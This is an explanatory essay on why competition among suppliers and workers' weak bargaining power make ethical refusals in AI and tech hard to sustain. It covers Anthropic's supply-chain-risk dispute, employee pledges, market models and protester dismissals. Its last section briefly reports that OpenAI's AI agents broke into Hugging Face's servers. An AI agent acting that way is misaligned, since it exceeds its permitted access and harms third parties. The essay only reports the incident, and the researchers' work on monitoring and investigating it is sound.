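In the next round, the refusal came from management at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company had no general objection to military work. The Pentagon, since renamed the Department of War, first used Claude in military operations in 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

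In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. This account comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

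The government could have bought from another firm. Instead, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) opens with a list of these measures. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

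There are two possible reasons why the department punished a supplier that it seemed able to replace. One is that Claude was hard to replace. The 180 days suggest that the department did not expect to replace it overnight. The other is that the penalty was meant to warn other suppliers that they might lose far more than one contract if they set limits. Both could be true, and the public record doesn't settle how much weight each deserves.

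Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. On 27 August she set aside the designation before her, writing that the record of evidence the government had submitted to justify its actions was "slim". In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit reviewed a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law. It refused in April to suspend that designation during the case, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

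On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. He pointed out that the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the September ruling stands, and the department may keep Claude out of its systems.

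The government's supporters don't accept that this was a punishment for having principles. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer argues that a company is free to decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for telling defence contractors to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

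### Letters across company lines

At the height of the dispute, staff at Google and OpenAI tried to stop their employers from taking Anthropic's place. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged company leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported an early count of 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By 28 February, 573 Google employees and 93 OpenAI employees had signed, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). The organisers confirmed that signers were current employees but let them stay anonymous in public.

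The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter understood the problem of the rival firm. In the letter, quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this strategy worked only if nobody knew where the others stood. But they were petitioning their executives and did not promise to stop work, so an executive who ignored them lost no labour.

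According to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, OpenAI signed its own military deal on the day the letter came out. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, OpenAI did not accept everything Anthropic had refused. But it still gave the Pentagon a replacement within about a day of the refusal.

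Google took longer. More than 100 of its AI staff wrote separately to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same two limits. Another group of workers demanded that Google, Microsoft and Amazon all "reject the Pentagon's advances", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. In April more than 560 Google employees, including over 20 directors, vice-presidents or senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work.

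The signers asked for a complete refusal because classified networks have no connection to the public internet, and they warned that Google's models could end up in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance without employees' knowledge, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Limits on use do little if the supplier can't see how its models are being used.

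Google signed despite the objections, and on 1 May the Department of War named it among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to stop the deal from inside, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind* in July. He describes senior managers insisting that Google wouldn't give in, and says nobody at the company evaluated the framework of limits he had drafted. The objectors also included Dean, one of the company's most senior scientists, who had publicly sided with Anthropic and signed a brief supporting it in court. Some staff resigned over Google's military work, including an engineer whose departure Biddle reported in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026).

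With eight suppliers under agreement, the Pentagon could lose any one of them and still have seven.

### Why no rival undid the end of Dragonfly

Google's staff did help end one project for good. In August 2018 The Intercept revealed that the company was building a censored search app for China, code-named Dragonfly. Google had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 rather than keep censoring results. About 1,400 employees signed a letter demanding more openness about such projects, and in November several hundred signed a public call to cancel the app. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

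Vice-President Mike Pence had also called on Google to drop the project, members of Congress had questioned Pichai about it, and human rights groups were campaigning against it. Google's privacy team objected to how the project's engineers were using search data from a Chinese website that Google owned. The Intercept reported in December 2018 that losing access to this data had in effect stopped the work. It is hard to say what the petitions would have achieved alone.

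Palantir took over Maven, but no other firm took over Dragonfly, partly because Dragonfly had no customer. The Pentagon had ordered Maven and could place the order elsewhere. Dragonfly was Google's own plan to re-enter a market, so when Google dropped it, there was no budget for a competitor to win.

Rivals were already offering censored search in China when Google ended Dragonfly, its own project to do so. Baidu dominated Chinese search and censored its results, and Microsoft ran a censored version of Bing there. Ending Dragonfly therefore did almost nothing to help people in China search freely. But if the aim was to keep Google from lending its engineers and name to censorship, or from handing over its users' searches, competitors could not undo that result.

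A protest is more likely to succeed against a firm's own venture than against a customer's order. It also helps if no other firm can do what the protesters object to.

### A proof that competition need not lower standards

Dewatripont and Tirole (2024) prove in *The morality of markets* that, under certain conditions, competition does not drag every firm down to the level of the least scrupulous, although Maven might suggest that it does. The working-paper version, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), sets out the model in detail.

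Each firm chooses a price p and an ethical standard a. The standard determines how much good each unit sold does for society, W(a), and how much the unit costs to make, c(a). It also lowers the product's value to buyers by an amount of money φ(a), which is negative if buyers like ethical products. Buyers compare firms by net price, p + φ(a). Each firm cares about its profit and, with a weight α, about the good or harm done by the whole industry, including what rivals do with any customers it loses.

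Writing P for the net price and D for the number of units the firm sells, its payoff is

[P − φ(a) − c(a)]·D + α·(social effect of the industry)

Now let the firm raise its standard slightly and adjust its price so that the net price stays the same. Buyers are exactly as well off as before, so none of them leave and D doesn't change. The firm's payoff changes at the rate

D·[α·W′(a) − c′(a) − φ′(a)]

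where the prime marks the effect of a slightly higher standard. The firm has found its best standard when the bracket is zero:

α·W′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The firm raises its standard until the value it places on the extra good equals the extra cost plus the discount needed to keep the buyer. This condition doesn't depend on the number of rivals or the shape of demand. More competition makes it more tempting to win buyers by cutting corners, but it also lowers profit margins, so each buyer won that way is worth less, and the two effects cancel.

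Suppose a safeguard costs $1 a unit and makes the product worth $3 less to the buyer, and the firm values the harm avoided at $5 a unit. If a rival sells without the safeguard for $20, the firm can include it and charge $17, giving up $4 of profit a unit for something it values at $5. If competition pushes the rival's price down to $12, the firm charges $9, and the safeguard still reduces its profit by $4 a unit.

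The proof needs three assumptions:

- Everyone is a consequentialist, in the sense that the moral weight of a choice is proportional to the quantity sold.
- Prices are flexible, so a firm can always compensate buyers for a standard they dislike.
- The cost of a higher standard is proportional to output.

Price flexibility is the condition most likely to fail. In the example, suppose a unit costs $6 to make without the safeguard and $7 with it. If the rival's price falls to $8, the scrupulous firm would have to charge $5 and lose $2 on every sale. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when firms differ in their scruples and have to break even, very intense competition pulls all of them to the standard of the least scrupulous profit-making firm. They call this a race to the ethical bottom. As evidence, they cite a 2005 study by Arnould and colleagues, which found that American non-profit hospitals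 gave more weight to profit in managers' pay when they faced more competition from for-profit hospitals.

In the model, a higher ethical standard costs a firm less if workers will accept lower pay to work there, and this saving survives even in the race to the bottom. Staff's ethical concerns would then withstand competition better than executives' would. But this part of the model assumes that all firms face the same costs, and that assumption is weaker when workers sort themselves between firms by how much they object to the work. Schneider and colleagues found in their laboratory markets that the people who minded a harmful job least ended up doing it. A firm that wants the Pentagon's business can hire such people and avoid most of the extra wages that a reluctant workforce would demand.

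### When customers see only the industry

Customers also have to know which firm deserves the credit. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, keep almost all of the model but let buyers observe only the industry's average standard. Their examples include the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which one firm's misconduct damaged a whole sector's reputation.

If there are n firms and one of them raises its standard by one unit, the average rises by only 1/n. The equilibrium condition becomes

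α·W′(a) = c′(a) + (1/n)·φ′(a)

When buyers value ethical conduct, φ′ is negative and works as a reward. The firm pays the full cost of behaving better but collects only one nth of the reward, and its rivals get the rest. Baland and Ferroni work through a case in which the condition reduces to a − v/n = α/(1 + a), where v is the amount buyers will pay for each unit of the standard. With v = 2 and α = 1, chosen here for illustration, the standards are:

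| Number of firms | Buyers see each firm | Buyers see only the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 2.30 | 0.80 |
| Very many | 2.30 | 0.62 |

The last figure is not zero because the firm has dropped only the good behaviour that buyers were paying for, and it keeps up the rest for its own moral reasons.

The result reverses when buyers prefer less ethical conduct (φ′ is positive). A high standard then drives buyers away, but because buyers see only the average standard across the n firms, a firm that raises its own standard bears only 1/n of the loss. More competition therefore leads to better behaviour.

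The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on military AI. It negotiates with each supplier separately, so it knows exactly which one is holding out, and Anthropic could not refuse unnoticed. Ordinary customers who might reward a company for restraint can't observe what its models do on a classified network. They can read that one company refused a contract term and another signed, and some will switch, but they can't check how much the difference matters in practice.

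### Refusing a contract outright

In both models a scrupulous firm stays in the market and sells a cleaner product at a discount, but the Maven protesters wanted Google to sell nothing to the project. D is zero for a firm with no sales, so its payoff is the same under any standard, and the equilibrium condition no longer determines which standard it chooses.

The effect of withdrawing then depends on where the customer goes. Dewatripont and Tirole's measure compares a firm's standard with those of the alternatives its customers would turn to, including buying nothing. If the customer would go to a less scrupulous rival, withdrawing makes the outcome worse. By this reasoning, Google should have stayed in Maven and bargained for limits if it expected its successors to accept fewer. Anthropic did roughly that with its two prohibitions, and it worked until the customer would no longer accept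 such limits.

At that point a discount was no use. The government rejected any restrictions, Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported, and there is no sign that Anthropic could have kept its limits by charging less. Dewatripont and Tirole have an example that fits this better, with two identical firms and a fixed price. Each firm has a cost of c per unit and chooses between a high and a low standard, and the customer prefers the low one. If both choose high, they split the business. Both will stay there only if

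(p − c)/2 ≤ α·[W(high) − W(low)]

The left side is the profit a firm gains by switching to the low standard and taking its rival's half of the market. The right side is the harm this would do, as the firm values it. But it is also always stable for both firms to choose the low standard. In that case the replacement excuse, that a rival would do the work anyway, is correct. If one firm raises its standard alone, the customer buys everything from the other, so the firm loses its half of the business and prevents no harm.

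"We Will Not Be Divided" describes this game. If the companies were stuck at the low standard only because each expected the other to give in, showing them where everyone stood could have moved both to the high one. That works only if the inequality holds, and it gets harder to satisfy as firms are added. With n equal firms, a defector gets the whole market instead of 1/n of it, so the left side becomes (p − c)·(1 − 1/n). This is half of the total profit with two firms and seven eighths with eight. A penalty for refusing, like the one the government imposed on Anthropic, also adds to the left side. By May 2026, an agreement among companies to hold out would have needed executives at all eight companies who cared a great deal about the harm.

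Many refusers also depart from the assumption of consequentialism, because they object to taking part whatever difference it makes. Dewatripont and Tirole consider a firm with this kind of objection. Its moral discomfort is the same whatever the size of the contract, but its profit grows with that size, so it is most likely to abandon its principles when the most money is at stake. Google's record fits this only loosely. It gave up $9 million of Maven work in 2018 and joined a $9 billion cloud contract four years later, but it had also withdrawn from the $10 billion JEDI competition, which few people expected it to win.

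The irrelevance result is therefore a good answer to the claim that markets always corrupt, but a poor guide to the Pentagon's AI contracts. It applies where a supplier can sell a safer version for less money, but not when one very large customer insists on having no limits and several firms can supply it.

### Asking the government to bind every firm

In July 2026, employees of AI companies proposed a way around the problem of rival firms. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is about the speed of AI development, not military use, but it describes the same obstacle. The signers write that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that automation.

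*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signers on 28 July. The total later reached 1,171. The signers wanted a slowdown to be possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. News reports overstated this by describing the letter as a call for a slowdown.

The letter's signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Executives who had competed for the same military contracts in the spring could sign the letter together because none of them would lose business by signing. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, but under a rule that all of them obey, nobody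 gains by being the last to agree. In the two-firm example, neither firm could choose the low standard under such a rule.

This is an appeal, in the terms used for the earlier documents, and no signer promised to stop work if the government did nothing. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that the laboratories would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

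The appeal also depends on a government that may not welcome restraint. Five months earlier, the same administration had penalised Anthropic for limiting how the military could use Claude. The signers asked for an international effort because a rule that covered only American companies would leave foreign developers free to take the lead, much as Palantir was free to take over Maven.

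## Why signatures do not hold: numbers, sanctions and the cost of refusing

Without a rule that binds every firm, a pledge can stop a project only if enough people keep it, and the number needed depends largely on how many people could do the work.

### How many people have to refuse

Some jobs, such as merging two files of personal records, need only one competent engineer. If n engineers are able to do the job, and each independently refuses with probability p, the chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ. Even if p is as high as 0.9, the chance that the job goes undone is 35 per cent with ten able engineers and about 0.5 per cent with fifty.

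Larger projects need a crew. If the employer needs m of the n people, the project stops once more than n − m of them refuse. The chance of exactly k refusals is

C(n, k)·p^k·(1 − p)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Adding this up for every k above n − m gives the chance that the project stops.

A project that needs 15 specialists from a field of 20 cannot go ahead if six refuse. If each specialist independently has only a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the project is stopped about 58 per cent of the time. In a field of 40, the employer can lose 25 people and still fill every post. At the same rate of refusal, the chance that 26 or more refuse is about one in 200,000.

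| Able workers | Workers needed | Chance that each refuses | Refusals that stop the project | Chance that it stops | Chance that a given worker is pivotal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 10 | 35% | 39% |
| 50 | 1 | 90% | 50 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 15 | 30% | 6 | 58% | 19% |
| 40 | 15 | 30% | 26 | 0.0005% | 0.0009% |

All of these figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues rarely do, because they read the same news and watch each other. Suppose that a scandal breaks half of the time, and that each of the fifty engineers refuses with probability 0.99 after a scandal and 0.81 otherwise. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all fifty refuse rises from 0.5 per cent to 30 per cent. For the 40 specialists, refusal probabilities of 0.5 after a scandal and 0.1 otherwise raise the chance of stopping the project from one in 200,000 to one in 50.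 Shared reactions help most when a pledge would otherwise be very likely to fail. With only 20 specialists, the same change slightly lowers the chance of stopping the project, from 58 to 50 per cent, because the work is now almost certain to go ahead when there is no scandal.

Lasting differences in people's willingness to refuse make a pledge less likely to hold. If nine of ten engineers would certainly refuse and the tenth certainly wouldn't, the average chance of refusing is 0.9, but the chance that all ten refuse is zero. Employers can also respond to the first refusals by offering the remaining staff more money or publicly punishing someone who refused, and either makes the next refusal less likely.

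### Who pays and who benefits

A signer who refuses faces the consequences alone, while everyone who wanted the project stopped shares the benefit, including colleagues who kept working. Economists call this a collective action problem. If everyone waits for others to make the sacrifice, nobody does, even when all of them would gladly do their part to end the project.

For a worker who cares only about the outcome, refusing is worthwhile if

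q·V > c

where c is what refusing costs, V is how much the worker would pay to see the project stopped, and q is the chance of being pivotal. Suppose refusing costs $100,000. In the field of 20 specialists q is 0.19, so the worker has to value stopping the project at more than about $520,000. In the field of 40, q is about one in 115,000 and the figure is $11.5 billion.

An unselfish person could still reach that sum by counting the harm to millions of strangers. Someone who refuses just to avoid taking part in harm doesn't need the calculation, like the participants in the gun experiment who avoided the job even though simulated workers would fill it. But organisers can form a picket line from such people only if there are a great many of them.

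Workers also have to guess how many others share their objection, and they may guess too low. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Most of the results concern the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. Thirty per cent worried about the military using their work, but the respondents estimated that only 17 per cent of the field did. The gap was wider for companies that invade people's privacy, which strongly concerned 22 per cent of respondents, against an estimated 1 per cent of the field.

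If those estimates are wrong, many people who would refuse alongside others stay silent because they expect to be alone. But the estimates could be right. The researchers acknowledge that people who answer surveys without being paid tend to be more socially engaged, so the respondents may have cared more than others in their field.

### Pledges that wait for numbers

A *conditional pledge* takes effect only once a stated number or share of workers has signed. In the field of 20 specialists, organisers could set the number at six, so that nobody who signs early risks a job before enough others have joined. If exactly six sign, any one of them can let the project go ahead by backing out. A signer who values stopping it at more than $100,000 therefore has a reason to keep the promise, even though the same person might have refused to act alone at odds of one in five.

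A pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed removes the fear of refusing alone, but it doesn't stop people outside the pledge from taking the jobs. If the organisers have undercounted and the field has 40 specialists, six refusals leave 34 people for 15 posts, so the six lose their jobs and the work continues. A threshold of 26 would have protected them, but perhaps only a dozen would have signed. The employer can also enlarge the field after the pledge takes effect, by training people, hiring abroad or buying software that lets a smaller crew do the work.

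The design has practical difficulties too. Organisers have to keep the names secret until they reach the threshold, because an employer who sees only four names can dismiss all four people. They also need a way to check that signers could do the job, since otherwise sympathisers from other industries could trigger the pledge.

No large ethics pledge by technology workers seems to have used this design. Never Again and the autonomous weapons pledge both bound people as soon as they signed. The best examples come from other fields.

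PledgeBank, a British website that opened in 2005, let people promise to do something if enough others promised the same. The campaign group NO2ID used it against the government's plan for a national identity card. Signers promised that they would refuse to register and would give £10 to a legal defence fund if 10,000 others would too, and the pledge passed that number within months. The government never compelled the general public to register, and its successor scrapped the scheme in 2010, so the promise to refuse went largely untested. NO2ID also had an advantage that engineers lack, because nobody else could register in a refuser's place.

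From 2001 the Free State Project asked American libertarians to commit to moving to a single state, and in 2003 its members voted for New Hampshire. Signers promised to move within five years of the 20,000th signature, which arrived in February 2016. This condition persuaded 20,000 people to sign, but by 2022, by the project's own count, a little over 6,000 people had moved.

The closest parallel in technology is a threat OpenAI's staff made in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days. The threat depended on what the board did, not on a set number of signatures. But staff could watch the list grow until almost everyone had signed, and no employer could have replaced them all in a week.

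Signing was also unusually safe. Microsoft had offered jobs to anyone who left, and a planned share sale that would have made many employees rich depended on the company surviving. Employees therefore had financial reasons to sign as well as loyalty, whereas an ethics pledge usually asks people to act against their financial interest.

### A promise without a penalty

The Free State signers who stayed at home faced no penalty, and neither does an engineer who signs an ethics pledge and later does the work it rules out. Friends may disapprove if they find out. Professional societies can do slightly more. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading society for computing professionals, can expel members who violate its code of ethics, but nobody has to be a member to write software.

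A code might still work by changing what people think is right. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

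Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure". The researchers based seven on questions that programmers had posted online and adapted four from an earlier study of business codes. Topics included collecting users' data, honesty with customers and reporting a problem. One dilemma resembled a dispute in which an engineer took self-driving car code home from the company Waymo. Participants could download company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Of the 29 students who had seen the code of ethics, 27 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who hadn't seen it.

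The code had little room to improve responses to that dilemma, but several others divided people much more evenly. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

The result is weaker evidence against codes than it appears. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general reminder about ethics. With about 30 students and 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The participants reported what they would do in an imaginary job, where neither choice had consequences for them. They had only read a code, and someone who has publicly promised to refuse a particular task may feel more bound by that promise. Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people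 made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect.

One comparison did show a difference between students. None of the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, was willing to write test-evading software in a similar dilemma, while some of the other students were. A vivid example may influence decisions more than a list of principles, although students who follow such news may have been more cautious to begin with.

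Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it alongside several other studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. The job-search survey by Abdalla and colleagues is later and more realistic, though it had no comparison group. All the respondents attended institutions that taught some AI ethics. When they ranked six considerations in choosing a job, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. The survey also showed some respondents examples of objectionable conduct by companies they had applied to, on issues they had said concerned them. Only 55 per cent of those respondents explicitly said they were now less likely to apply.

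### What a refuser can lose

Engineers who lose their jobs for refusing often lose more in shares than in salary. Technology companies pay many engineers partly in shares that they earn over about four years. An engineer who leaves one year into a $400,000 grant would usually give up $300,000 of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew its threat to take back departing employees' shares after journalists reported it.

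Some engineers also risk losing the right to stay in the country. Workers on an H-1B visa, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners, generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. A colleague with citizenship and savings risks much less by signing the same pledge. The Never Again organisers had this inequality in mind when they asked supporters not to press anyone to sign.

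The job market also matters. In the survey by Abdalla and colleagues, Canadian respondents were especially likely to say they were desperate for work. One wrote that avoiding homelessness would justify an internship with Satan. People who feel this way before they have a job are unlikely to give one up on principle soon after getting it.

Even people employed to raise ethical problems bear much of the risk of doing so. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible AI workers at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to their aims, but managers rewarded product launches and measurable results, and ethics workers had little authority to delay a launch. Speaking up therefore became a personal risk, and a greater one for people from marginalised backgrounds. Frequent reorganisations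 also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, which would make a joint refusal harder to organise.

The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get a small sample. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who talked refused to let the interviewer record them because they thought it might endanger their position.

### Refusing work that is legal

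American law gives little protection to most workers who refuse work on ethical grounds. In every state except Montana, a private employer can generally dismiss someone for any reason that the law doesn't specifically forbid. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to punish most private-sector staff for acting together over pay and working conditions, but it offers little to employees who object to what the company makes or whom it sells to. It also excludes supervisors, so a senior engineer who manages a team may not be covered.

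In 1953, the Supreme Court ruled that a television station in North Carolina could dismiss technicians for disloyalty after they protested about its product. During a dispute over their contract, the technicians had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes and did not mention the dispute.

Workers who protest against a product have more legal protection if they can connect it to their own or their colleagues' working conditions. In April 2020 Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had organised staff over the company's effect on the climate and had also spoken up for warehouse workers during the pandemic. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the 1935 National Labor Relations Act, found the dismissals illegal, and Amazon settled in 2021. An engineer who refuses to improve a drone's aim usually cannot make that connection.

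Employees have more protection if the work is illegal. California, for instance, bars employers from retaliating against someone who refuses to take part in breaking the law. But much of what technology workers pledge not to build is legal, and the customer is often the government.

A professional oath may not protect a worker who refuses. Grace Pierce, a doctor in New Jersey, objected when her employer, Ortho Pharmaceutical, wanted to test a liquid medicine containing saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She left the company and sued, arguing that continuing would have violated her Hippocratic oath. In 1980 the state's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but held that the oath did not clearly forbid the research. Most lines in the oath that Suskind drafted for AI engineers are just as general. By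 the court's reasoning, a promise not to build a particular kind of database would be clearer, but a court would still have to accept that it expressed public policy and not just the signer's conscience.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes whistleblower protections at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. An employee who warns the authorities about a catastrophic risk may be able to rely on the law, but it was not written for someone who declines an assignment.

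### What happened to protesters at Google and Microsoft

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, tried to count the actions taken by workers at these two companies. A search of a US newspaper archive from the 1980s to 22 March 2025 returned 11,859 articles. Two people checked the titles, read 1,201 articles in full and kept 154 that described actions by workers. From these they extracted 153 actions by individuals or groups, including lawsuits, leaks, petitions and resignations.

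There were 33 anonymous leaks, 33 passive internal protests such as petitions, and 25 lawsuits. Workers acted most often over their own pay, benefits or employment status (43 actions), followed by diversity and identity (24). Opposition to war and support for Palestinians together accounted for 22. So moral objections to a company's customers were a fairly small part of the record, even at two companies known for such protests.

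Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla suggests that harsher treatment of protesters may be one reason, but newspapers may also have lost interest. The archive missed many actions that only smaller outlets covered, and only about 40 per cent of the actions also appeared in a separate database of collective action in technology. The count also leaves out whether the actions worked, so it can't show which kinds of protest succeed.

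Abdalla asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare four at a time from a list of 37, picking the most and least effective and the most and least risky. Five people completed the full exercise and others did parts of it. Riskier actions generally ranked as more effective, with a correlation of 0.58. Strikes and disruptive protests at work ranked high on both counts. Quitting quietly ranked well below quitting in protest for effectiveness, but almost as high for risk.

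These are the opinions of a few committed activists, and Abdalla is an advocate too, arguing in the paper that the movement needs a more radical wing. But the rankings show the difficulty organisers face. A petition attracts thousands of people because signing is safe, and for the same reason it puts little pressure on the company. Abdalla points out that a firm can easily replace two protesters but would struggle to replace two thousand.

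Google's response to protest became much harsher after 2018, when it agreed not to renew the Maven contract. In April 2024 employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, and the protest group No Tech for Apartheid soon put the total at about 50. Google said everyone it dismissed had been directly involved in disrupting work, but the group said some had only been nearby. Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board.

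Google's parent company had about 180,000 employees, so it had lost fewer than one in 3,000 of them. The protest did not end Nimbus. Israeli officials had anticipated this kind of pressure, and the contract reportedly barred the suppliers from cutting off service because of a boycott. Abdalla lists such clauses and retaliation among the reasons recent protests have achieved less than the early ones.

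Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr in October 2024, and more dismissals followed. In April 2025 two engineers interrupted the company's 50th anniversary celebrations to protest its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed one and cut short the notice period of the other, who had already resigned. It dismissed another engineer in May for interrupting a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and four more people that August after protests that included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

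Microsoft then made a partial concession. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered an outside review. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because its terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

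The staff protests had kept attention on these contracts for more than a year, but Smith credited the newspaper's reporting with prompting the review. The company acted within seven weeks of the story, and a shortage of engineers did not force it to. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to transfer it to Amazon. If it did so, Microsoft's withdrawal ended only the company's own part in the surveillance.

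Many of the organisers who lost their jobs were still campaigning years later, according to In These Times. But they could no longer withhold their work from the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can put their jobs at risk without refusing anything. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

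OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies, but gave no details. In a later statement, quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

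The researchers gave different accounts of what each had done. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they exceeded their job mandates. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the incident. He said the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR.

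Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

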